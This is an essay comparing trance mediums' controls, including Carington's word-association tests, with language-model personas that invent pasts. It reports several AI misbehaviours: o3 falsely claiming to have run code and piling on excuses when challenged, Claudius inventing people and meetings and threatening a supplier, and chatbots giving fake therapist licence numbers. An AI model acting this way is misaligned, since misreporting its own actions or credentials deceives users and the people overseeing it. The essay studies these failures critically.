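The doubt affects some of Soal's claims more than others. The medallion and the house are remarkable only if nobody at the sittings could have known about them, and we depend on Soal for that. The Ferguson case requires less trust in him, because communicators commonly picked up sitters' ideas, as Flournoy and Hall had already found with other mediums. Soal also admitted that he had been taken in, though the admission partly served his interest, since he used the case to argue for telepathy. John Ferguson is a plausible illustration of how a sitter's ideas can supply a communicator's life story, but not proof that this happened.

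### Carington's alternative to questioning the controls

By the 1930s investigators had been questioning controls about their lives for nearly fifty years. An article in The Spectator (1935) compared this method with how a court might treat someone claiming to be the missing heir to a dukedom. The conclusion usually remained a matter of opinion.

Whately Carington, a British psychical researcher, tried to replace these opinions with measurements. Between 1934 and 1937 he published three papers on what he called the quantitative study of trance personalities. He used the word-association test, which Carl Jung had made well known in psychology. An experimenter calls out a word, and the person answers as quickly as possible with the first word that comes to mind, such as "grass" for "green". The experimenter goes through a list of about a hundred words, timing each answer with a stopwatch, and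 later repeats the list to see whether the answers are the same.

A long delay or a changed answer suggests that the word has a special, usually emotional, meaning for the person. Because people have had different experiences, each should hesitate over different words. The Spectator compared the resulting pattern with Bertillon measurements, the bodily measurements that police used to identify criminals. Carington could give the same list to the medium when she was awake, to her control and to the communicators, and compare the patterns.

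The test did not require the control to say anything about its past. The control could give a false name, forget its sister or invent a medical college without affecting the result. The experimenter used the name a speaker gave to decide which column to put the reaction times in, but he did not have to believe it.

Carington originally expected that if the control was a secondary personality, the test would reach the part of the mind it shared with the medium, and the two would show similar patterns of response. He thought a clear difference would come close to proving that the control was somebody else.

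### An invented example

The figures below, which are not Carington's, show how such a comparison works with six words instead of a hundred. Each is the time, in seconds, that the speaker took to answer.

| Word | Medium awake | Control | Communicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mother | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Green | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Money | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| River | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
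| Child | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The control answered faster on average, but one person's speed can also vary from day to day, so it is more useful to compare which words were slow for each speaker. The medium took 0.9 seconds longer than her average to answer "mother", while the control answered it 0.6 seconds faster than its own average. The pattern was reversed for "road".

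A correlation coefficient sums up this relationship in one number. It is +1 if two patterns rise and fall together perfectly, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, the experimenter multiplies the two speakers' deviations from their averages for each word and adds up the results, which here gives −1.36. He then divides this by a figure for how much the two sets of times vary. The squared deviations add up to 1.90 for the medium and 1.12 for the control, so the correlation is

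−1.36 ÷ √(1.90 × 1.12) ≈ −0.93.

The medium and control therefore have nearly opposite patterns. The same calculation for the medium and the communicator gives about −0.04, so their patterns are unrelated.

### Feda and Uvani

Carington found significant differences between mediums and some of their trance personalities. But he also found that a normal person could produce such differences by adopting a "pose". The person only had to imagine different circumstances and take on a different attitude, without having to change the answers to particular words. A difference alone was not good evidence of a separate mind, so Carington's original test had failed.

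Leonard's control, Feda, tended to respond quickly to words that Leonard answered slowly when awake, and the reverse. Carington called this "countersimilarity". The Spectator reported the same pattern for Eileen Garrett, an Irish-born medium, and her control Uvani, who claimed to have been an Arab soldier centuries earlier. Garrett was never sure whether Uvani was a spirit or a part of her own mind.

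Opposite patterns can be evidence that two personalities belong to the same person. Two unrelated people should have unrelated patterns, once the experimenter has allowed for words that are hard for everyone. A girl who died around 1800 would have no reason to hesitate over exactly the words that a twentieth-century medium finds easy, so a reliable opposite pattern suggests that something connects them.

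The Spectator's explanation was that the medium had repressed certain experiences and the control had gradually developed around them. A word connected with these experiences would make the medium hesitate, but not the control. The article concluded that there was "no reasonable doubt" that Feda and Uvani were secondary personalities. This supported Sidgwick's view that controls are phases of the medium, without relying on any of the controls' mistakes.

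This claim was too confident, because the reaction times might show a connection between Leonard and Feda but could not show that repression had caused it. Leonard might have been playing a character very unlike herself, and a carefree child could answer quickly where a reserved woman would pause. A spiritualist could also argue that a spirit had to push the medium's thoughts aside to speak, and that this disturbed the spirit's own reactions. The simplest explanation is that Leonard and Feda shared a mind, and whether repression or unconscious acting produced Feda matters little to her life story.

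The communicators did not show the opposite pattern. The Spectator therefore thought their claims to independence deserved more attention than the controls' claims, but allowed that they might be only dramatic poses. Charles Drayton Thomas, a Methodist minister who had helped to collect the data, published his own comparison in 1935. He found a close relationship between the two regular communicators and some distance between Feda and Leonard, but did not try to interpret this. Thomas believed he was in touch with his dead father and sister. If they were the two communicators, a family likeness might explain their similar reactions, but so might the fact that both spoke through Leonard.

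### The statistical objections

In 1937 the psychologist Robert Thouless reviewed Carington's work in more than fifty pages of the Society for Psychical Research's *Proceedings*. One section covered Carington's conclusions and "recantations". In others he examined how Carington had measured similarity and difference and tested his results for significance, whether each personality was consistent with itself, and whether the controls really were countersimilar. A mistake on any of these points could create or hide a relationship between two personalities.

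If a communicator hesitated over different words every time, his pattern would have almost no correlation with the medium's, whoever he was. Suppose the medium's and the communicator's patterns each correlate only 0.25 with themselves from one session to the next. Even if their underlying patterns were exact opposites, the expected correlation between them would be only about −0.25. So the communicators' lack of countersimilarity could mean that they were independent of the medium, or merely that the measurements were poor.

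The arithmetic can also produce countersimilarity. Some words are slow for nearly everyone, which makes any two people's times look alike. To remove this effect, an experimenter might subtract from each time the average of the medium's and control's times for that word. In the invented example, "road" took them 1.6 and 2.6 seconds, an average of 2.1, so the medium is 0.5 seconds below the average and the control 0.5 seconds above. They will be on opposite sides of the average for every word on which their times differ, so any two people would seem perfectly countersimilar.

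Averaging over more personalities reduces this effect but does not remove it. With five unrelated personalities whose times vary equally, the expected correlation between any two of them is −0.25. Testing other people to measure how difficult each word is would be safer, because a finding like Carington's is convincing only if the method of calculation could not have produced it.

The conditions of the experiment could also affect the results. A medium's reactions in trance might change because she was tired or had already heard the list when she was awake. Repeating the list on several days, in a different order, would help with both problems. The person with the stopwatch also knew who was supposed to be answering, and a mechanical timer would help with that.

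G. N. M. Tyrrell, another member of the society, raised a more basic objection in 1936. He cited what he called the Gatty experiment, which seemed to show that people could change their reaction times by "a mere act of volition". If so, the times could not identify a person nearly as well as a thumbprint. Tyrrell also asked whether the test measured the conscious self, the subconscious or only the nervous system. Nobody knew which of these would survive death, so a real spirit might fail to reproduce the reactions he had when alive.

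Tyrrell's last point makes the spirit hypothesis harder to test, because it excuses failures in advance. But his point about volition was a serious problem for anyone hoping to prove that a communicator was independent. It was less of a problem for countersimilarity, since a pose that altered Leonard's reactions would still be Leonard's.

One of two stronger tests suggested by the Spectator was to give the same communicator the word test through two different mediums. If the communicator's two patterns matched each other but not those of the mediums, it would be hard not to conclude that something outside both women had influenced them. In his third paper, Carington tried to remove the mediums' effects from the communicators' results, and Thouless devoted a section of his review to the comparisons between mediums.

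The other test would compare a communicator's reactions with those recorded before the person died. The Spectator wrote that most critics would accept a close match as virtually conclusive. Researchers could have started collecting such records from living volunteers, but they had none for an Indian girl who died around 1800, so even this test could not have confirmed Feda's story.

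## Language-model personas that invent a past, 2022–2026

A language model is a computer program that learned from text and never had a childhood, so any childhood it describes is invented. Investigators don't need to check its account against parish registers, as they might have done for Feda. An experimenter can also ask the model the same question hundreds of times, change one instruction, and see whether it still describes a childhood.

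Such stories drew wide attention in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published a conversation with the company's model LaMDA, which he believed was sentient. When he asked what gave it pleasure, LaMDA's answer included spending time with friends and family. Lemoine pointed out that it often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, and asked whether it realised it was making them up. LaMDA's reply was that it was trying to empathise. This explanation came from the same process as the classroom story, so it is poor evidence of why the model produced that story.

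### How a model comes to describe itself

A language model writes by predicting what comes next in a text. It assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. A program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, the model is trained to make these predictions on a huge amount of human writing. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a lawsuit against the company behind the chatbot site Character.AI, lists books, articles, code and social media posts among the usual sources.

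Nearly all the text that language models learn from was written by people with pasts. When a stranger describes nursing a dying parent and then asks, "Have you ever been through anything like that?", the reply in human writing is often "Yes, when my mother..." and almost never "No, I am a computer program." A model that has learned only from such writing will tend to reply with a story about its mother.

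Developers then train the model to write as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant with a name and a maker. They show it sample conversations and reward the replies they prefer. This makes the model much more likely to answer "I am an AI" when asked directly what it is, though that answer may remain less likely in situations the training did not cover.

A company that uses the model can reshape the character with a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation begins. For example, in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment, a model ran a small shop in the company's office. The prompt described the model as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. It also called the model "a digital agent", but most of the other details would have suited a human shopkeeper.

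The conversation shapes the character too, because the model bases each reply on what has already been said, including its own earlier replies. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, tested how long this influence can last. Chen used prompts and several turns of conversation to lead small open-weight models either to act as the user's only support or to direct the user towards other people, then replaced the prompt with a generic one and continued both kinds of conversation with identical neutral remarks. The two kinds stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. Chen did not test whether an invented childhood would persist in the same way, but any detail a model invents, such as a mother, also becomes part of the text it continues.

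None of these steps requires the model to look anything up about itself. It can name its developer correctly because training or the prompt supplied the name, and describe a working-class childhood because human writing contains thousands of them. This doesn't settle whether the model also represents its persona's claims as true.

### Stories in return for stories

In July 2026 Chen also reported how often a model invented a life for itself, which Chen called "self-confabulation". The first test found almost none, because the user relied increasingly on the model for support and gave it little occasion to talk about itself. Chen then used conversations in which the user described a concrete experience and asked the model to respond in kind. In these, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it replies, invented an autobiography on about 40% of turns. It mentioned pets, a working-class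 childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

The inventions appeared in 39% of the model's written reasoning and 36% of its replies. By this measure, the false past usually appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in a reply.

The rate rose from almost nothing to about 40%, so it depends heavily on the user's request. Asking the model to reply in kind is close to asking it for a story, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary conversations. Still, the model could have answered honestly by saying it had no such experience and asking more about the user's.

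Chen repeated the test with different instructions.

| Instructions | Turns with an invented autobiography |
|---|---|
| Main test | 39% |
| Plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Main test, plus a rule that the model has no past | 1% |
| Main test, plus an unrelated rule | The rule did not remove the inventions |

Under the plain prompt, which gave the model no special character to play, it still invented a past on more than a fifth of turns. Chen concluded that the behaviour was a tendency of the model and not simply obedience to a role. But the lower rate suggests that the original instructions contributed a good deal. The unrelated rule served as a placebo, without which a critic could have argued that any extra instruction makes a model more careful.

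The experiment shows that the model could answer these users without inventing a life when given the no-past rule, but not how long the rule would hold. Chen cites evidence that characters assigned by a prompt fade over long conversations, and argues that one instruction is weak against an accumulated conversation history. By the same reasoning, a no-past rule might fail in a long, intimate exchange unless the developer repeated it.

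Chen does not name the model used in this test or give the number of turns, so a reader cannot tell how widely the result applies. The study also did not establish whether invented pasts make users more dependent. A paired comparison across 19 dialogues gave a Bayes factor of about 1.1, so the results were only about 1.1 times as likely with an effect as without one. No human users took part, so Chen could not have observed dependence in a real person. Chen considers the behaviour a failure even without such harm, because it deceives someone who is disclosing a real experience.

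### The laptop o3 did not have

Models also claim to have just done work that they never did. In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model that OpenAI released the same month. Transluce had given o3 no tool for running code, but o3 often told users it had run code. In one conversation it claimed that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

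When users challenged these claims, o3 tended to add detail. One user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 said it had tested its answer with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error and said it could not recover the original number because it had closed the program. Transluce found similar claims in OpenAI's other reasoning models, and fewer in its GPT models.

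Transluce suggested several causes but could not test them because it had no access to OpenAI's training. Training that rewards correct final answers might not penalise a guess presented as a calculation. OpenAI's system also discarded o3's reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an earlier answer, it could no longer read its working. It could admit this or produce a likely account. In human writing, people who explain how they calculated a large number have usually used a computer, so a likely account would mention one.

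Users described similar behaviour after the release. One, an alternate candidate for a Fulbright grant, asked about the chances of being promoted. The model put them at about one in three and, when asked for sources, cited private chats and in-person question sessions, which a chatbot cannot attend. Another user was looking for somewhere to buy oatmeal. Within eight seconds, o3 replied that it had made several phone calls to check details about a Blue Bottle café, though the calls would have taken longer than that. Each of these accounts is a single anecdote.

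OpenAI later worked on getting models to report their own conduct accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model gives its answer and then a separate "confession", which trainers judge only on honesty. Admitting that it broke an instruction or cheated on a test raises the model's reward. This suits cases like the laptop, because a developer can compare the confession with a log of what the model did. A developer can tell that a model's claim to a childhood is false without any log.

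### Claudius and the blue blazer

The shopkeeper in Anthropic's experiment was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed "Claudius". For about a month in 2025 it ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, consisting of a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to its customers, Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. The safety company Andon Labs supplied the human labour.

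On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another supplier. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. That is the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, so this part of its invented past evidently came from its training text.

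The next morning Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model could not wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. At some point it noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes then recorded a meeting with the security staff, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, and nobody had planned a joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person.

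Claudius had explained one invented past by inventing another. The second story met the objections better because in it Claudius admitted to being a program and still gave a reason for everything it had said. Claudius also put the story in its notes, which may have mattered. Anthropic had given it a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. When Claudius consulted the notes later, an invented meeting would look the same as a real one.

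Claudius's system prompt stated that it was a digital agent and that humans could do physical tasks for it. This did not prevent the episode, whereas Chen's rule nearly eliminated invented pasts. But Chen's rule dealt directly with the past, while Claudius's instruction came in the middle of a list about stock and fees. Claudius had also been running for weeks, and nothing in Chen's account suggests that the test of the rule lasted as long.

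Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or why it ended. The company acknowledged that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius's messages were presented to it as email but went through Slack, and Andon Labs played the part of a wholesaler without saying so. Such deception might cause failures that would not otherwise occur. The episode happened in one run of one model, and Anthropic warned against concluding from it that such crises would be common in the future.

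### Chatbots with therapists' licences

On some websites, users create characters for other people to talk to. Many of these characters are doctors or therapists, whereas Claudius's developers never asked it to be human. In April 2025 a 404 Media reporter asked one of these characters, on Meta's AI Studio, for its credentials for the article *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*. It claimed a doctorate from an accredited programme, certification by a national board and more than ten years' experience. It also gave a licence number, LP94372, and offered to help the reporter verify it. Most of the therapy bots the reporter tried gave similar answers, and all the numbers were invented.

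The Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to US regulators that June. According to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, the federation built a character on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say that it was licensed. The character still said that it was licensed in North Carolina and working on a Florida licence, that this was its first year, and that it was still building up its caseload. It also gave a false licence number. This is harder to excuse than the earlier cases, in which someone had set the characters up as therapists and one could argue that they were only playing the part.

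This was a single character, and the result may have depended on how the federation worded the instruction. Still, the small caseload follows from the claim about the first year, since a new therapist would have few clients. The story was coherent because its parts often occur together in human writing.

Meta responded with a scripted denial for conversations about licensed therapists, but characters that had nothing to do with therapy also recited it whenever a user mentioned licensed therapists.

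In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued the company that owns Character.AI. A department investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked "Emilie", a chatbot whose public description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the complaint, Emilie told him that it had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain. When he asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, it said that it was, added that it "did a stint in Philadelphia for a while", and gave an invalid licence number.

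Emilie's creator may have written a longer description that visitors could not see, and Imperial College might have been in it. Philadelphia is less likely to have been there, because the investigator was the one who brought up Pennsylvania, and a link to Philadelphia would explain why a British doctor had a licence in that state. By 17 April 2026 the site had recorded about 45,500 interactions with Emilie. Users had exchanged 46 million messages by mid-2025 with another Character.AI therapist, whose name included the words "I'm a licensed CBT therapist".

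The news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigation on other sites. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. In the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. All of these products are built on models that predict text, so text prediction alone does not make it inevitable that a product will give a false licence number. The developer's training and instructions evidently make a large difference.

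The conversation most clearly affected the Replika character's answers. When the reporter first asked whether it was a doctor, it said it could not give advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it produced a licence number on request. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

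### Naming the wrong developer

A model can be wrong about its origins even when nobody has given it a character to play. Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 models for *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) and found that seven confused their identity with that of another model or company. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of its conversations online, many of which name OpenAI. A model trained on enough of them may give the same answer when someone asks who made it.

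Some developers also deliberately train their models on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Sunbowen Lee and colleagues (2025) treated a model's mistakes about its own identity as a sign of distillation. They used software designed to get round a model's safeguards to generate many prompts, and looked for answers that contradicted the model's real identity. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most answers of this kind, while Claude and Doubao gave very few.

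The two studies disagree about what such mistakes mean. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confused models were hallucinating rather than simply copying or reusing the models they named. Lee and colleagues treated the contradictions as traces of copying. A wrong name fits both explanations, since a developer could have collected ChatGPT's conversations on purpose or picked them up with the rest of the web. Lee's prompts were meant to dislodge the model's usual answer, so the results measure how firmly developers had fixed a model's identity and give little indication of how often an ordinary user would see the wrong name.

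### A year of invented memories

In the summer of 2025 the writer Heather Renze used ChatGPT to draft a gift book of 366 daily entries about her own life. Each entry told a first-person anecdote and drew a lesson from it. Records of her past existed, but ChatGPT received only a template, two sample days containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day.

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) compared the main scene of each entry with her two memoirs, about 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and other documents. Every scene received one of four verdicts.

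| Verdict | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 |
| Weak | Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to connect it with | 108 |
| Contradicted | The scene asserts something false about her life | 19 |

Of the 366 days, 354 (96.7%) failed verification. Renze uses "fabricated" only for the 19 that the records contradict, because an event can happen without leaving a record.

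The high failure rate is not very surprising, because the models had to produce an anecdote about one woman's life every day from a handful of facts and could hardly avoid inventing. Several errors recurred in different months, including children she did not have, ocean voyages she had not made and a car crash in adulthood. (She had been in a serious crash as a teenager.) The 12 verified scenes were mostly facts about her career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years.

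An AI model also assigned the verdicts, and Renze personally ruled on only four points. Two other AI raters each checked a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original verdicts on whether a scene was verified in 57 and 59 cases, partly because raters who reject nearly everything will seldom differ. They agreed on the exact verdict only 63% and 82% of the time. For example, one entry had her working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She had certainly worked there, but no document mentioned the hours, and the raters disagreed on whether the scene was "weak" or "unverified".

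An AI model drafted the paper under Renze's direction. An earlier version of the paper's disclosure wrongly described the verdicts as entirely human work, and an outside reviewer caught the mistake.

To test whether newer models did better, Renze gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the 2025 instructions for the same 60 days. Neither produced a verified scene. She then gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records and told it to use only supported material and to say when it did not know. This time, ten of its 60 scenes passed verification.

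Chen's no-past rule worked far better, probably because the task was easier. Chen's model only had to leave out its childhood, while GPT-5.4 still had to write a page about a memory. The book covers one life, so its percentages cannot be used to predict results for another author, but they show that a model can have the right employer and city and still invent what happened there.

### Hallucination, confabulation or lying

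Writers disagree about what to call these cases. Anthropic wrote that Claudius "hallucinated" both its conversation with Sarah and an account for customers' payments. "Hallucination" is the usual word for any false statement by a language model, but in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there. A model that makes up a colleague has not perceived anything.

Smith, Greaves and Panch argued for "confabulation" on these grounds in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023). Renze, following Peiqi Sui and colleagues, also uses the word because her entries were fluent, confident stories that filled gaps in what the model knew. The word describes an invented childhood much better than "hallucination" does, but it is still a metaphor, because psychiatrists first applied it to patients who had lost memories and the model never had a childhood.

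The word "confabulation" also implies that the speaker does not mean to deceive. Chen calls the behaviour "self-confabulation" and, in the same paper, a form of deception. The two descriptions are consistent only if "deception" means giving the user a false belief, intentionally or not. 404 Media's headline used "lie", which implies intent. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater rejected all three terms in favour of "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

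Their term suits a system trained to produce likely text, but it fits less well when the model has also been trained to be accurate. For example, it does not explain why ChatGPT refused to claim a medical licence while Replika's character gave one. Pennsylvania's lawsuit does not use any of these words. State law forbids unlicensed medical practice, and the Pennsylvania Department of State made no claim about what Emilie believed or intended.

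## How model personas compare with trance controls

Writers have compared language models with mediums since at least 2021, when Nicholas Carr likened OpenAI's GPT-3 to Georgie Hyde-Lees in Rough Type's *The automatic muse*. Hyde-Lees began producing automatic writing for her husband, the poet W. B. Yeats, four days into their honeymoon in 1917. Carr thought GPT-3 resembled her because it rearranged the words of the past into something a reader had to interpret. Tenille McDermott wrote about the same couple in Griffith Review's *Ghostwriting in the machine*, but she was more interested in the listener. She argued that the spirits' messages repeated the couple's own occult beliefs back to them, and that chatbots do much the same for their users.

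Baldur Bjarnason's essay on softwarecrisis.dev compares chatbots with stage psychics, who make statements that would fit almost anyone and let the listener find a personal meaning in them. He adds that warnings about "hallucinations" excuse a chatbot's mistakes in advance, like a psychic's warning that the spirits may be hard to hear. The comparison explains why a flattering or vague reply appeals to users, but not how a chatbot can write a correct computer program, because a user cannot make a program run by finding meaning in it.

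Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, compared language models with hypnotised people. They argue that both respond automatically to cues, monitor themselves poorly and give plausible but false reasons for their actions. Their claim that models have no supervisory system is too strong, since they also report that asking a model to check its work can greatly reduce its errors. Eleanor Sidgwick had earlier made a similar comparison for mediums, likening Piper in trance to a hypnotised person.

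These writers mainly discuss how the words arise and why people believe them. The table below compares the life stories instead. None of these writers makes the table's pairings or the later comparison between Carington's word tests and lie detectors.

| | Trance controls | Model personas |
|---|---|---|
| Steady manner, changing facts | Phinuit kept his voice and jokes but changed his surname | Claudius remained a shopkeeper while its account of itself changed |
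| Borrowed material | Leopold's identity came from a scene in a Dumas novel | Claudius gave the Simpsons' home address |
| Title without training | Phinuit did not recognise the French name for couch grass | "Emilie" gave an invalid medical licence number |
| Excuses when caught | Phinuit blamed his English patients for his lack of French | o3 said it had closed the program it had used |
| Adopting suggestions | "Hodgson" accepted Hall as an old friend | A Replika character became a doctor after a reporter told it that it was one |
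| Similar characters | Several controls said "evolute" for "evolve" | Personas with different profiles often answer alike |

### How far the likenesses go

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to explain how a model's character can stay consistent without being fixed in advance. A person playing the game picks an object at the start and keeps it in mind. A model with nowhere private to write the object down does not pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

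A model persona's past could work the same way. The prompt and the conversation so far establish its manner, which shows in every reply, but its mother's name is undecided until somebody asks. Phinuit's manner also showed at every sitting, while his family rarely came up. But Phinuit remembered earlier sittings and still contradicted himself about Josephine. A model usually has no record of earlier conversations, so a contradiction between two of them is less surprising.

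Shanahan and colleagues also explained where a model's characters come from. The training text contains many novels, screenplays and biographies, and a conversation that begins like a familiar story tends to continue like one. A model in a love triangle, for example, will start to play the rejected lover. Flournoy asked the people around Hélène Smith and found out how Leopold had become Cagliostro. A critic of a chatbot can seldom trace a character in this way, partly because, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes, companies do not publish the data they use to train commercial models. The Simpsons' address is unusual in having only one likely source.

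Model personas and trance controls are least alike when they claim professional titles. Phinuit had little of a doctor's knowledge, while a present-day model can name medicinal plants and give a great deal of other medical information. Medical questions would therefore have been a poor way to expose Emilie, but a check of the state's licence register did so at once. Phinuit's ignorance of medicine, by contrast, was better evidence against him than any register.

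When a model persona or a trance control agrees with a suggestion, its agreement is weak evidence, even if the suggestion is true. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes a user who told a ChatGPT model that it was excessively agreeable, and the model agreed. The user was right, but an excessively agreeable model might have agreed with the opposite claim too. Hodgson had the same problem when he suggested an explanation for Phinuit's lack of French and Phinuit adopted it.

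### Many characters from one model

Sidgwick cited the controls' shared words and interests as evidence that Piper was the author of them all. Researchers already know that a language model produces all of its personas, so they can use them to find out how alike characters from one source are.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, into 2,000 profiles. They discarded 856 as incomplete or inconsistent and asked eight models to play the other 1,144. For each persona, the models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves three times in character. For the questionnaire, the researchers also had answers from 2,058 Americans for comparison.

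The researchers measured how much of the range of human answers the personas covered by drawing a small region around each person's answers and counting the regions that contained at least one persona. They also estimated complexity, roughly the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ. These are the results for the human group and five of the models.

| | Share of human regions reached | Complexity |
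|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 100% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 16% | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 6% | 22.3 |

Seven of the eight models scored about half the human figure or less for complexity. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, produced answers that varied more than people's do but lay almost entirely outside the human range. CoSER-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on characters from literature, and that training made its personas more alike. It chose the middle answer, "3", 83.7% of the time. But on the moral scenarios it used a wider range of answers than any other model, so a model that makes its characters too similar in one task may not do so in another.

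The personas kept the most obvious parts of their profiles. On average, 89% of self-introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The models also exaggerated the traits they expressed. The gap between Qwen3-32B's personas with high and low levels of a trait averaged 13.7 within-group standard deviations, and psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge". Piper's "Sir Walter Scott" was a similar caricature, who said "bonnie" to show that he was Scottish.

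The models were playing people with different profiles from the human volunteers, which might explain part of the difference. But when the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the 2,058 volunteers' own profiles, its answers still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out as the volunteers' did. Most of the models were small, and the study did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the largest models may do better.

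These results give some support to Sidgwick's reasoning, since one author can give similar traits to characters who should have little in common. Variety alone, however, is weak evidence of separate minds. James Hyslop thought Piper's controls were too varied and distinct to be one woman's acting, but a single model, MiniMax-M2-Her, wrote the most varied self-introductions. Three by the same persona differed almost as much as three by different personas.

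### What nobody could do with Piper

A model's developer and release date are on record, so anyone can check its answers about them. But a correct answer does not show that the model has examined itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may truthfully call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it was trained to.

Researchers can also rerun a conversation with a model and change one thing. Piper's controls remembered earlier sittings, so an investigator couldn't repeat a question under the same conditions. Hall never learned how "Hodgson" would have responded to a real niece's name, because he had already asked for Bessie Beals, a niece he had invented. With a model, he could have started the same conversation a hundred times with an invented name and a hundred times with a real one.

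Piper was easier to investigate in one respect, because she had a waking life and some of Phinuit's errors matched it, such as the German Metz and the spelling she had seen in Hodgson's notes. A model has no life outside its work that could supply a mother or a home town. Its false childhood comes from the lives of millions of strangers, so the details do not point to anyone in particular.

Lodge could also distinguish an honest Mrs Piper from a Phinuit who fished for information. A model's closest equivalent to a waking self is its default assistant, the character that developers train it to present when nobody asks for another. Researchers can now look inside the model to investigate whether the assistant's knowledge persists while the model plays someone else.

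### Does a model treat its role as true?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this question with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they collected false statements it would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

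While a model processes a sentence, its network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers used 800 true and 800 false sentences to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a sentence was true. They scaled its scores so that the average false sentence scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If playing Darwin made the model treat the aether as real, the score for a sentence saying that the aether exists should rise towards 1.

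After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B almost always gave the persona's name and birthplace as its own, but its scores for the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The researchers also inserted such a belief as the model's own answer and then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the persona would also have accepted. It often retracted the claim while staying in character. The trance control Phinuit similarly gave up his surname but continued to present himself as a dead doctor.

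The role had some effect, because the model defended false statements less than 1% of the time when the persona would have rejected them. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written account of the character and on the character's reflections about itself, had a larger effect. The model then defended the persona's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. Scores changed even more after training that was not meant to create a character. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can become malicious in general, and in one such model the scores for false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. So a model can play a part without much change in what it represents as true, but some kinds of training change both how it behaves and what it represents as true.

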